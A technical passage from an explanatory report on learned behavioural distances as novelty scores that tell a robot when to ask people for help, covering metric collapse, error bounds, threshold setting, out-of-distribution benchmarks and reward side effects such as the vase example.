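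For an on-policy distance, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove a tighter limit, which uses the largest difference between average rewards under the current policy instead of the full range of rewards. This explains the problem that Liao and colleagues raised, in which every distance is 0 until the agent finds a reward. The problem can sustain itself because the policy uses the same embeddings, so the agent cannot tell states apart and is unlikely to find the reward.

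Rare rewards nearly collapse the distance too. If transitions are deterministic and the agent has settled into a steady pattern of behaviour, the average distance equals $c_R/(1-c_T)$ times the average reward difference. For example, if a robot walks a loop of 1,000 steps and earns a reward of 1 at a single point, two random moments have different rewards about 0.2% of the time. With $c_R = 1$ and a discount $c_T = 0.99$, the average distance is about 0.2, out of a possible 100. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong measured the ratio of average distance to average reward difference while training on a version of a pole-balancing game with rare rewards, and it approached the predicted value.

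"Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning" proposes two remedies for collapse. One adds a reward for surprise, like Pathak and colleagues' curiosity bonus but with a fixed maximum. The other also trains the encoder to predict the agent's action from the states before and after it. Both keep states apart, but not according to how harmful they are. The surprise reward shrinks as predictions improve, so a threshold set early in training would soon be wrong. The distance also bounds differences in total reward, including surprise, rather than in task reward alone. An encoder trained to predict actions can still leave out a hazard such as a forklift. If rewards are missing from the log, a designer can fill them in with a model's predictions, but errors in those predictions will affect the distance.

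### When embeddings blow up

The opposite failure, in which distances grow without limit, comes from the network that predicts next embeddings. Suppose it places the next embeddings of two states 2% farther apart than the states' current embeddings. At a discount of 0.99, the target is then the reward difference plus $0.99 \times 1.02 = 1.0098$ times the current distance, so the distance grows with every round. Any stretch above about 1% causes this growth at a discount of 0.99, while at 0.9 the stretch has to exceed about 11%.

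Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that the equation keeps a single solution, within the same limit $D$, if the predictions never leave the set of possible states. They enforce this by shortening long vectors, so that all embeddings and predictions stay inside a ball of radius

$$\frac{c_R(R_{\max}-R_{\min})}{2(1-c_T)}$$

Two points in this ball can be at most the permitted distance apart. The designer must know the range of rewards, and a range taken from the log may be too small to cover a hazard worse than anything in the log.

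In the pole-balancing game, where the agent earned rewards only while the pole was within 1% of the usual range of angles, DBC's embeddings grew very large and the agent failed. With the cap, it reached the maximum score. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, every method without the surprise reward scored near zero, and DBC with the surprise reward was unstable. Only agents with both the cap and the surprise reward succeeded. In two simulated robot tasks with camera images, the full method beat DBC whether or not videos were playing in the background. However, the capped embeddings sometimes all ended up near the maximum length, which Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong take as a sign that other forms of normalisation may work better.

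### What an imperfect model does to the guarantee

The value bound for an exact distance loosens when a network supplies the distance. Three errors matter. Let $E_\phi$ be the largest gap between the embedding distance and the distance that solves the equation with the learned model, $E_r$ the largest error in the average reward, and $E_P$ the largest Wasserstein distance between true and predicted next states. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove how each affects the metric. With $c_R = 1$ and $c_T = \gamma$, their results combine to

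$$|V^\pi(s)-V^\pi(s')| \le \delta\big(\phi(s),\phi(s')\big) + E_\phi + \frac{2}{1-\gamma}E_r + \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}E_P$$

Suppose a new state scores 1, $E_\phi$ is 0.5, $E_P$ is 0.1 and the rewards are exact. At a discount of 0.9, the values can differ by at most 3.3. At 0.99, the bound rises to 21.3 because the prediction error $E_P$ is multiplied by 198. The full theorem concerns a simplified process that merges nearby states, where the errors are multiplied by a further $1/(1-\gamma)$.

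Each error is a maximum over all states, including those the robot has never seen. If the model predicts a reward of 2 for the shortcut with the hole, $E_r$ is 12 and the bound grows by 240, though no distance in the hallway can exceed 120. The formula therefore describes how errors add up, but it cannot be used to guarantee that a score is accurate in an unfamiliar place. It also requires the ordinary Wasserstein distance. For the 2-Wasserstein distance that DBC uses, the result on the metric error applies only if $c_T$ is below about 0.71.

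A smaller $c_T$ reduces the effect of errors and makes training steadier. With both weights at 0.5, DBC performed much better on the pole-balancing game, where rewards are rare. But for rewards between 0 and 1, the smaller $c_T$ adds a term of $2c_R(\gamma-c_T)/((1-\gamma)(1-c_T))$ to the bound on $c_R$ times the value gap. With these weights and a discount of 0.99, the term is 98, so the bound allows a value gap of at least 196. The bound is therefore uninformative, because values in such a problem never differ by more than 100.

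### Fitting the rewards to the distance

With a discount of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and the usual weights, behavioural distances can reach $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. SimSR uses the cosine distance, $1-\cos\theta$, which cannot exceed 2. Two states whose rewards differ by 0.02 at every step should be 2 apart, and two whose rewards differ by 1 at every step should be 100 apart, but the cosine distance is at most 2 in both cases. No threshold on a score based on it can therefore separate a slight, lasting loss from a severe one.

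The designer can fix this by scaling the rewards before training so that the largest behavioural distance fits within the range of the embedding distance. Here the designer would multiply rewards by 0.02. In the hallway, where distances can reach 120, the factor is 1/60. The hole is then at 0.2 instead of 12, the forklift is at 0.15 instead of 9, and the threshold of 5 becomes 0.083. The ranking is unchanged, but an error of 0.05 in the cosine distance now corresponds to 3 units of reward, enough to move a state across many thresholds. The scale should also stay fixed after training starts. Some training code rescales rewards continually, which would change the meaning of the threshold.

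With a cosine distance, embeddings cannot blow up because they all have length 1, but the encoder can still collapse them by mapping every state to the same point on the sphere.

### Signs to watch during training

The average distance between random pairs of logged states is the easiest number to track, and the designer should plot it with the average reward difference for the same pairs. With MICo's sampled target and long runs in the log, the ratio of distance to reward difference should settle near $c_R/(1-c_T)$, which is 10 when $c_R = 1$ and the discount $c_T$ is 0.9. If the distance shrinks while the reward difference stays the same, the encoder is merging states it should keep apart. If both shrink, the rewards are the cause, and changing the network won't help. A ratio that keeps rising above its expected value suggests that the distances are blowing up.

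Collapse can also be partial, with states spread along one line while every other difference disappears. The average distance may then look healthy. To detect this, the designer computes the variances $\lambda_i$ of the logged embeddings along their principal directions and tracks the effective dimension

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The effective number of dimensions in the embeddings is 50 if 50 directions vary equally and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. Some decline during training is normal, since a good encoder discards irrelevant details such as wall colour. A fall to 1 or 2 in a building with many kinds of hazard is suspicious, and the designer should check whether states with known differences in reward still have different embeddings.

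The residual, the gap between the embedding distance and its target, is harder to interpret because random outcomes keep it above zero even when the distance is correct. When the robot compares an ordinary hallway with the 30% forklift hallway, the sampled target is 9 in 30% of draws and 0 otherwise, so the correct distance of 2.7 still leaves an average squared error of about 17. The designer should therefore average the signed errors over many pairs of the same kind, which should bring them close to zero for a correct distance. If the average distance stays too small for the farthest pairs, the formula probably cannot represent distances that large, as with the cosine distance and unscaled rewards.

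A residual near zero can be just as misleading. A collapsed encoder fits its targets perfectly on a log with constant reward, and a free distance network can fit the targets while the encoder learns almost nothing. Roh and colleagues' test can detect the second problem by freezing the encoder and training only the distance on the same log. If the error falls as far as it did when the encoder was learning, the low error was not evidence that the embeddings had improved.

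## From a distance to a score and a threshold

A trained distance only compares two states. The designer still has to choose what to look up in the log, which logged cases to compare it with, and how large a distance should make the agent stop and ask. The closest existing example is PLOFF, a 2021 algorithm by Dadashi and colleagues that learns a policy from a log while staying close to the logged data. PLOFF uses its score during training and never asks for help, but designing it required most of the same choices.

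### States or state-action pairs

PLOFF looks up pairs, each made of a state and an action. Let $x$ and $y$ be two such pairs, leading to the next states $u$ and $v$. Their distance solves

$$d(x,y) = |r(x) - r(y)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{b}\Big[d\big((u,b),(v,b)\big)\Big]$$

where $b$ is a random action, the same one in both next states. Two pairs are close if they give similar rewards now and if random behaviour afterwards also gives similar rewards.

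The score depends on the action the agent is about to take, as do the pair distances of Liao and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues. Scoring state-action pairs takes one search for each action the agent considers, rather than the single search per decision needed to score states.

A low score on a pair means the log contains something with a similar outcome, but that outcome may be bad. If the log includes one fall into a hole, with its reward of −10, taking the shortcut into a new hole is at distance 0 from that record. So the robot should also ask when the value it expects is too low. The nearest pair may also involve a different action. If the log contains only the two actions in the ordinary hallway, the shortcut with the hole is 12 from the logged shortcut but 11 from the logged main path, so the score is 11.

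Dadashi and colleagues average over random actions instead of taking the worst case, partly because, they say, the maximum can make training unstable. For an alarm, the drawback is that averaging dilutes the effect of a single bad action. Suppose one of ten actions in the next state loses 12 more than it would in the logged case. The average adds $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$ to the distance, while the maximum would add 10.8.

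When transitions are deterministic, the equation provably has a single solution, and sampled updates provably converge to it if every combination of pairs keeps being sampled. When transitions are random, the sampled updates do not converge to it.

### Which neighbour, and how to find it

The score is again the distance to the nearest logged case, which is now a pair:

$$d_D(s,a) = \min_{(\hat s,\hat a) \in D} d\big((s,a),(\hat s,\hat a)\big)$$

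The minimum distance over a large log is sensitive to errors because it tends to come from a record whose distance the network underestimates. Suppose a new state is truly 9 away from each of 10,000 logged states, and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The smallest estimate will be about 5.2 and the tenth smallest about 5.9. With a threshold of 5.5, the state would be flagged as unfamiliar if the score is the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour, but not if it is the distance to the nearest. A real network's errors are correlated, so using the tenth-nearest neighbour would probably help less.

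A room that the robot has visited three times has only three close records, so a score based on the tenth nearest neighbour still treats it as unfamiliar. The ten nearest neighbours can also be successive camera frames from the same second, which provide little more evidence than one frame. The designer can avoid this by counting at most one neighbour per episode. A small $k$, such as 3 or 5, then limits the effect of a single bad record without making rarely visited places look unfamiliar.

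PLOFF reduces the computation needed during training by searching for neighbours in advance. It trains on 128 million sampled transitions, and its largest log has 2 million records, so comparing every sample with every record would take at least $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ distance calculations. Dadashi and colleagues instead train a second network, which embeds states alone, and use it to find the 50 nearest logged neighbours of each logged state in advance. During training, PLOFF computes the pair distance only to those 50 candidates. The neighbour search uses a kd-tree, a data structure that sorts points by their coordinates so that a search can skip most of them. Even for the largest log, this search took no more than a couple of hours on about 50 processors.

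The shortlist works because training only evaluates states in the log. A robot in a new state has no shortlist, so it has to search the log live. It has time to do this, since a robot that makes 20,000 decisions a day makes one every 4.3 seconds. Comparing an embedding of 32 numbers with 2 million records takes 64 million subtractions and multiplications, which an ordinary computer finishes in a fraction of a second. A faster control loop or a much larger log would need an approximate search.

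Approximate search may cause the robot to ask unnecessarily but not to overlook a hazard, because missing the true nearest neighbour can only make the returned distance larger. A kd-tree needs an ordinary distance between embeddings, so it can't use MICo's formula, which gives nonzero self-distances, or PAMD's, whose weights change with each pair. The designer can instead collect a few hundred candidates with a plain distance and then rank them with the trained distance.

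### What the learned distance added

PLOFF turns the distance into a bonus for staying near the log:

$$b(s,a) = Q(s,a)\, e^{-\beta\, d_D(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the learned value of the action, and $\beta$ was 0.5 in the final experiments. An action at distance 0 gets the full bonus, one at distance 1 gets 61% of it, and one at distance 5 gets 8%. PLOFF adds the bonus when it estimates values and when it improves the policy, with a separate weight for each. The smaller bonus acts as a penalty on actions far from the log.

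Dadashi and colleagues compared this with two versions of the same algorithm, one using plain Euclidean distance and one with no bonus. They used 12 logs of simulated walking and running robots and 12 logs of a simulated hand that opens doors, hammers nails, turns a pen or moves a ball. Scores are normalised so that 0 roughly matches a random policy and 100 an expert. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the reported spread.

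| Distance used for the bonus | Locomotion | Hand manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 48.0 ± 5.4 | 45.0 ± 5.7 |
| Euclidean | 47.0 ± 5.7 | 43.2 ± 4.3 |
| No bonus | 7.3 ± 3.0 | −0.6 ± 0.5 |

Staying near the log accounts for almost all of the improvement, and the choice of distance adds only a point or two. Across the 24 logs, the learned distance scored higher on 11, Euclidean distance scored higher on 9, and they tied on 4. The learned distance leads on hand manipulation only because of one log, of an expert moving the ball, where it scored 107.0 and Euclidean distance scored 77.3. Without that log, Euclidean distance would be slightly ahead.

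The inputs explain much of this. The states in these tasks are lists of fewer than 50 numbers, mostly positions, angles and speeds, and nearly all of them affect how the robot moves. They don't include things like wall colour, and small changes in a joint angle usually have small effects, so Euclidean distance is already close to a task-relevant one. In camera images, repainting a wall changes thousands of numbers while a hole may change only a few, so a learned distance has much more to correct. Dadashi and colleagues did not test camera inputs.

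The comparison also included no changes to the environment, such as new holes or forklifts, that a cautious robot has to notice. The policies ran in the same simulated environment that produced their logs, so they could reach unfamiliar states only through their own actions. A good score therefore shows only that a distance restrains a policy well.

The learned distance has its own weakness when rewards are rare. In a small grid with one rewarding cell, it took the walls into account but merged many of the states far from the reward, which is a mild form of collapse.

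### Distance to an average

More recent work has used behavioural distances to score novelty directly, though for agents that seek it. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes TEB, an agent that learns from camera images when rewards are rare, a setting in which the bisimulation metric can collapse.

TEB replaces the recorded rewards with predicted ones. A network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each state and action, and the reward term is the average difference between two random draws from these predictions. The standard deviation has a lower limit, so the term never reaches zero. Where all true rewards are 0 and the predictions have standard deviation $\sigma$, Liang and colleagues show that the average distance is positive and at most

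$$\frac{c_R}{1-c_T} \cdot \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\sigma$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, $c_R = 1$ and $c_T = 0.9$, the limit is about 1.13. This limit prevents total collapse but does not show which states differ. If the predictions were equally uncertain everywhere, the exact solution would put every pair of states at 1.13, including a state and itself, so a threshold would flag either everything or nothing. In practice, the predictor is trained on rewards summed over several steps, so its output also carries some information about later rewards. That helps the agent, but the proof that the distance bounds value differences assumes that predictions match the immediate reward on average.

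To measure novelty, TEB takes a batch of transitions and averages their predicted rewards and predicted next embeddings into an artificial anchor. The potential $\Phi(s)$ of a state is its behavioural distance to this anchor, and the agent's bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A bonus of this form does not change which policy is best. Liang and colleagues chose it because using the metric itself as a reward "does not reliably reflect meaningful novelty" and may encourage the agent to make only local moves. Their objection is about exploration rewards, and they did not test distance to a log as an alarm, but it is still a reason for caution about using the raw distance that way.

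TEB had the best peak success rate on five of six robot tasks with camera images. On the task of pushing an object backwards, it reached 98.4%, against 65.0% for the next best method. Using the batch average as the anchor worked better than using a random state or the starting state. In seven mazes without rewards, TEB also covered more ground than ten other methods, though its lead in the hardest maze was only 0.47 to 0.46. The agent received its position directly in the mazes and had no reward to predict, so the bonus probably measured little more than how far the next position was from the average one.

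Distance to the average logged state and distance to the nearest one can give opposite answers about whether a state is familiar. Suppose half the hallway states in a robot's log have embeddings at 0 and the other half at 10, so the average is 5. A new state at 5 is at distance 0 from the average, although it is 5 away from anything the robot has seen. A logged hallway at 0 gets a distance of 5, even if the robot has walked through it a thousand times. A robot that used distance to the average would therefore ask for help in familiar hallways and act on its own in the unfamiliar one. The average also moves when the log gains more records from one building, which changes the scores for all other buildings. An exploring agent can tolerate this because it only needs a rough push away from typical states, but a robot that has to decide when to ask for help needs the distance to the nearest logged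 state.

*BILE* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also builds exploration on a behavioural metric. To guard against collapse, it adds to the reward term the error of a network that predicts the next state. Like the surprise reward, this error shrinks during training, so a threshold set early does not keep its meaning. The bonus depends on how the embedding changes from one state to the next and on a randomly drawn vector, which the policy also receives. Different vectors send the agent in different directions, and in simulated homes it saw more of the building than agents using other methods. The bonus rewards a kind of movement and does not compare the present state with the log, so the agent can still earn it in a corridor it has visited many times.

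### Setting the threshold

A designer can derive the threshold from the largest acceptable error in value. Suppose the agent's value may differ by at most 4 from the estimate at the familiar neighbour. The estimate may be wrong by 0.5, and errors in the trained distance add 2.3, as in the earlier example with a discount of 0.9. The threshold is then $4 - 0.5 - 2.3 = 1.2$. At a discount of 0.99, the same errors in the distance add 20.3, so no threshold meets the tolerance. The method is principled, but it depends on error sizes that nobody can measure in places the agent has never seen.

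The other way to set the threshold is to start from the number of interruptions that people will accept. A robot that makes 20,000 decisions a day and raises false alarms on 1% of them asks for help 200 times a day. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, which *ANCHOR* used to call a state highly novel, it would ask 1,000 times. If the staff can answer only 20 requests a day, the false-alarm rate can be at most 0.1%.

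To find the matching threshold, the designer sets some whole episodes aside before training, computes the score of every step in them against the rest of the log, and takes the 99.9th percentile. If the designer held out single steps instead, the steps just before and after each one would still be in the log, so the scores would be too low and the threshold would cause far more alarms than planned. The estimate also needs many held-out steps. With 10,000, only 10 are above the 99.9th percentile, and chance alone moves that count by about 3 in either direction. The real uncertainty is larger because successive steps resemble each other.

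A low false-alarm rate per decision can still interrupt most episodes. If an episode has 500 decisions and false alarms are independent, a 1% rate per decision would interrupt 99.3% of episodes at least once. For a robot that has to finish its rounds, it makes more sense to take the highest score in each held-out episode and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. Then about 5% of ordinary episodes contain a false alarm, which is 2 of the 40 episodes a day. In practice, false alarms often come in runs, so the equivalent rate per decision can't be calculated from the episode rate alone.

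When hazards are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most requests false alarms. If 2 of the 20,000 decisions are dangerous and the score flags both, a 1% false-alarm rate adds about 200 false alarms, so only about one request in a hundred concerns a real danger. People who answer such requests may well start approving them without looking.

Meeting a false-alarm budget doesn't show how many hazards the score misses, because the held-out episodes are ordinary ones. If the budget gives a threshold of 3 and the value tolerance gives 1.2, using 3 will miss hazards that score between the two. The designer can lower the threshold and accept more requests, keep it and accept larger losses, or try to reduce both errors by improving the distance or the log. The threshold also keeps false alarms within budget only while the robot's surroundings resemble the held-out episodes. After a building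 is repainted, a Euclidean score on images might exceed its threshold at every step, while a good behavioural distance would keep the alarm rate about the same.

### Testing the alarm

Researchers have built common tests for such alarms. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed the physics of simulated environments or corrupted the images, and ensembles of networks detected the changes best among three methods. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault, ranging from sensor noise to a stuck engine control. Their trained agent lands a simulated spacecraft, using a state of eight numbers and four engine actions. Each fault starts a third of the way into an episode of up to 500 steps.

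The detectors learn from 30 clean episodes and score 20 episodes with each fault. Five of the nine faults alter the recording after the flight. The other four act during the flight, because a faulty engine changes where the spacecraft goes next. The table averages over all nine. The false-alarm column gives the share of clean steps that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps. Delay is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm at the detector's own threshold, or 334 if no alarm comes.

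| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of a learned model of transitions | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics over a window of recent steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density of logged cases nearby | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Distance to the average, scaled by the spread of the data | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
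| Growth of small differences between runs | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Running total of deviations | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

The detector that ranked states best was also the slowest to raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues attribute the delay to its threshold, which was the highest score on held-out clean data, while most of the others used a high percentile. When the threshold is the maximum, one unusual clean step sets it, and collecting more clean data can only raise it. Even the best false-alarm rate in the table would produce about 7,600 requests in a day of 20,000 decisions. The detector based on nearby cases ranked states better than the one based on distance to the average. This fits the argument for nearest neighbours, although the two detectors also differ in other ways.

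The benchmark compares scores from faulty and clean flights at the same moment, because some scores rise during any flight. When Mittag and colleagues compared early steps with late ones instead, the detector that tracks the growth of small differences reached 0.901, though it was close to guessing in the same-moment comparison. Testing a score by comparing the start of an episode with its end can therefore make it look better at detecting faults than it is. The hardest faults to detect were delayed observations, where the best detector reached 0.697, and an engine fault that affected only one of the four actions, where it reached 0.636.

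None of the eight detectors is a behavioural distance. A user could add one, since the framework records rewards and actions and accepts any detector that can learn from clean episodes and return a score per step. But the labels count every step after a fault begins as anomalous, even if the spacecraft lands as well as before, so a behavioural distance would lose points for correctly giving low scores after a harmless fault. A fairer test would also record how much each fault reduces the reward and count an alarm as correct only where the agent would have done badly.

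### Letting the distance decide when to ask

There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 in which a behavioural distance decides when an agent asks for help, although a keyword search of preprints could have missed one. The nearest case is *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the MICo distance to measure how differently two runs of a tool-using language-model agent would turn out from the same conversation. It replaces the reward difference with a score from another language model that compares two actions, giving 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and ½ if the relation is unclear.

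Their score is the distance from a state to itself, which shows how much the agent's own choices vary. MICo's nonzero self-distance was a defect for a novelty score, but here it is useful. After training, a small network computes the score at each turn in one pass, without any extra runs. A designer could also use the score's guarantees to set a threshold. If the score is 0.1, at least 80% of the agent's choices at that point fall into a single group of equivalent actions, provided that the judgements of equivalence are correct.

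Abichandani and colleagues fine-tuned agents with the score as a reward, to make them more consistent. In seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, the agents' progress varied less between runs. In the eighth, it varied more relative to its average, partly because the agent failed more often on one of the tasks. They note that the score does not distinguish consistent failure from consistent success. The robot at the hole takes the shortcut on every run, so its score there would be 0 and it would never ask.

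## Fewer false alarms, and hazards that the reward does not mention

Under the bisimulation metric, the hallway with repainted walls and the hallway with a vase on the shortcut are both at distance 0 from the logged one, because neither change affects the robot's rewards. The robot therefore raises no false alarm about the paint, but it also gets no warning about the vase and may break it. No threshold can flag the vase without also flagging the paint.

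### One condition behind both zeros

Two states are at distance 0 under the metric exactly when they are bisimilar, meaning their rewards agree now and keep agreeing whatever the agent does.

Luo and colleagues use this to prove that the exact metric filters out noise completely. They split each state into a task-relevant part $x$ and a noise part $e$, which changes by itself and never affects the reward. Two states with the same $x$ but different noise therefore have the same reward. A transport plan can pair their next states by drawing one new value of $x$ for both and drawing the noise separately. Every pair in this plan also shares its $x$, so if pairs with the same $x$ are at distance 0 in one round of the calculation, they are at distance 0 in the next.

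Wall colour fits these assumptions. The vase doesn't quite fit, because the robot can break it and the noise is assumed to be independent of the robot. But the proof never uses that independence. It only requires that the rewards and the next $x$ depend on nothing except $x$ and the action. Whether the vase is whole, broken or absent affects neither, so the theorem removes the vase as well as the wall colour.

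Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong write that merging functionally similar states makes an embedding robust to distractions. But Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) write in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* that representations built from rewards may discard features that are irrelevant to the current task but essential in others.

### The hallway under each distance

The table lists the distances from the logged hallway and adds the hallway with a hole in the main path. The robot takes the shortcut in every row except the one for a robot that always takes the main path. The threshold is 5, or 0.5 for the policy similarity metric, whose distances are much smaller. Unlabeled cells are correct.

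| Distance | Repainted walls | Vase on the shortcut | Hole in the shortcut | Hole in the main path | Forklift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 10, false alarm | 1, missed | 1, missed | 1 | 1, missed |
| Bisimulation | 0 | 0, missed | 12 | 11, false alarm | 9 |
| On-policy, always the shortcut | 0 | 0, missed | 12 | 0 | 9 |
| On-policy, always the main path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| Policy similarity | 0 | 0, missed | 1 | 0 | 0, missed |
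| Controllable features (one-step guessing) | 0 | 0, missed | 0, missed | 0 | 0, missed |

Only the robot on the main path makes no errors, because it bypasses the vase and the hole in the shortcut. But it earns a reward of 1 when it could earn 2, and it avoids errors only while it keeps this policy. Every robot that takes the shortcut fails to notice the vase.

### When the policy reacts to the paint

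The repainted walls have a distance of zero under exact distances, but designers usually train on-policy ones. Luo and colleagues prove that the on-policy bisimulation metric filters out noise if the policy ignores it. If the policy reacts to the noise, the distance between states that differ only in noise may be positive, even for an optimal policy.

Suppose the main path gives 1 at once and a further 1.11 at the door. At a discount of 0.9 it is then worth 2, the same as the shortcut. A robot that takes the shortcut between white walls and the main path between blue ones is optimal in both hallways. But the immediate rewards differ by 1 and the discounted rewards at the doors differ by another 1, so the on-policy distance between the hallways is 2. With a threshold below 2, the robot asks for help because of the paint, although its choice of path has lost it no reward. In the earlier example,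 an alarm about paint was justified because the robot avoided a better shortcut when the colour changed. Here the on-policy metric also raises an alarm, even though the two paths are equally good.

Training adds further errors. The reward differences should come from the current policy, but the stored transitions come from older policies, and other losses shape the encoder at the same time. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether trained distances filter noise in practice.

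### What 370 configurations showed

Luo and colleagues ran the largest test of this so far. They compared five methods that have a distance loss (DBC, DBC with capped embeddings, MICo, RAP and SimSR) with two that don't. One was soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm on which they built all the others. The other was DeepMDP, which also trains SAC's encoder to retain enough information to predict the reward and the next embedding.

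The 370 configurations combine simulated robot tasks with kinds of noise:

- 200 give the agent a list of numbers such as joint angles, plus extra numbers drawn at random (20 tasks with 10 noise levels each).
- 30 also mix the random numbers with the real ones, so that each input contains some of both.
- 84 use camera images with six kinds of background, from a clean one to colour videos and random pixels.
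- 56 use camera images whose backgrounds at test time differ from those in training.

Most earlier studies trained on grayscale videos and judged a method only by the agent's return. Luo and colleagues also measured filtering directly. They take an observation as an anchor and compare its embedding with two others. The first shows the same task-relevant state with different noise, and the second is a random observation. Let Pos be the average distance to the first kind and Neg the average distance to the second. The denoising factor is

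$$\mathrm{DF} = \frac{\mathrm{Neg} - \mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg} + \mathrm{Pos}}$$

If new paint moves an embedding by 1 and random states are 4 apart, the factor is $3/5 = 0.6$. The factor is 1 if noise has no effect on the embedding, and 0 if noise moves the embedding as far as a change of state does.

In the main comparison, SimSR did best on most tasks with numerical inputs, and RAP did best on most tasks with images. SAC and DeepMDP were competitive on both, and DBC, a common baseline, came last. The popular grayscale videos were barely harder than a clean background, while random pixels were the hardest. RAP's success is weak evidence that its distance helps, because Luo and colleagues used the settings in its published code, and they remark that one of these "actually almost disables metric learning".

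They then looked for the cause of the differences on six tasks with numerical inputs and strong noise. One change was layer normalisation, which gives each embedding a standard average and spread and then applies a learned scale and shift. The table gives the average return out of 1,000 over the six tasks, calculated from their results for each task.

| Method | Distance loss | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
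|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMDP | no | 364 | 790 |
| SimSR | yes | 776 | 772 |
| DBC with capped embeddings | yes | 520 | 570 |
| SAC | no | 435 | 546 |
| MICo | yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | 399 | 491 |
| DBC | yes | 226 | 312 |

With layer normalisation, DeepMDP matched SimSR's performance without using any distance. SimSR already normalises its embeddings, so it had nothing to gain from layer normalisation. SimSR also trains its encoder to predict the next embedding, and its performance dropped sharply without this training.

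The last experiment isolates the distance loss. An agent using SAC with layer normalisation collects the data and learns through its own encoder, while only the distance loss trains a second encoder on the same data. All methods therefore use the same states. This prevents differences between policies from affecting the comparison, since a policy that keeps returning to similar states can inflate the denoising factor.

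The distance losses alone filtered out some noise, but less than predicting the next embedding did. Adding a distance loss to next-embedding prediction generally brought no improvement. Layer normalisation helped the prediction methods substantially and the distance methods only a little. Luo and colleagues conclude that the distance loss adds only marginal benefit of its own. They attribute MICo's low denoising factor to its nonzero distance from a state to itself.

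This is strong evidence against crediting the distance loss with the gains in earlier papers, but the isolated test covered only six tasks, all with numerical inputs and the same noise in training and testing. The researchers also measured the denoising factor with straight-line distance for every method, which may disadvantage MICo and RAP because they train with a different distance formula.

The denoising factor only partly tests whether a distance suits a novelty score. An encoder that kept only the robot's position would score a perfect 1, even though it would put the hole at distance 0. The factor also compares the effect of noise with the distance between random states, while a novelty score uses the distance to the nearest logged state. If neighbouring logged states are 0.3 apart and the threshold is 0.5, paint that moves an embedding by 1 causes a false alarm, even when the factor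 is 0.6.

Training an encoder only to predict next embeddings doesn't impose any particular distance between two states, as Luo explains in a summary of the study. Many embeddings allow accurate prediction, including one that copies the whole input, and the limited size of the embedding probably accounts for much of the filtering. A distance of 3 in such an embedding does not correspond to any amount of reward, so the designer can set a threshold based on an acceptable false-alarm rate, but not on an acceptable loss of reward. A sensible compromise is to train the encoder by prediction with layer normalisation, freeze it, and fit a behavioural distance on top. The isolated test did not cover this arrangement, so the designer would have to check it.

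### The vase in the side-effects literature

Better filtering would worsen the problem of hazards that the reward does not mention, because a perfect filter removes everything the reward leaves out. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) introduced the standard example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its way. The robot will probably knock the vase over if that is faster. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but there may be too many things the robot could damage to list them all, including electrical sockets and walls.

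A reward that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly assigns no value to the rest. The agent may then cause major damage for a tiny gain, which in the hallway is 1 unit of reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists scratched furniture and collisions with people among the things a reward for moving a box leaves out.

Someone who favours task-relevant distances can reply that the fault lies in the reward, not the distance. The bisimulation metric only guarantees that nearby states have similar best values under the given reward, and both hallways have a best value of 2. A robot that maximises this reward will break the vase whichever distance it uses. On this view, the designer should correct the reward, which would correct both the policy and the distance.

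This would be a good answer if the distance only had to help the robot earn reward, but a score that decides when to ask has to work when the designer has overlooked something. If the designer had foreseen the vase, the reward would penalize breaking it, and a well-trained robot would already walk around it. A score made from the same reward has the same gaps as the policy, so it gives no alarm when the policy does harm that the reward omits. The score is therefore least useful where the robot's objective is incomplete, which is where people most want the robot to ask.

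The score therefore needs some information that the task reward does not contain. A generic distance is not necessarily better, since Euclidean distance missed the vase too.

### Charging for the vase

The most direct source is an extra reward. If the designer subtracts 1 from the reward whenever the vase breaks, the shortcut in that hallway gives 1 instead of 2. The main path still gives 1, so the largest difference over the two actions is 1, and the bisimulation distance rises from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot now ignores the paint and flags the vase, the hole and the forklift.

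At the earlier threshold of 5, it would still miss the vase. A charge of $c$ puts the vase at distance $c$, so the designer has to decide how much a vase is worth compared with the losses that the threshold tolerates. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) grades side effects by severity, from mild ones that people can largely ignore to safety-critical ones. The designer could use this grading to set the charge. The paper also classifies side effects by whether the agent can avoid them, because some tasks cannot be completed without any. If vases stand on both paths, retraining the robot on the corrected reward doesn't help, and the robot still has a reason to ask.

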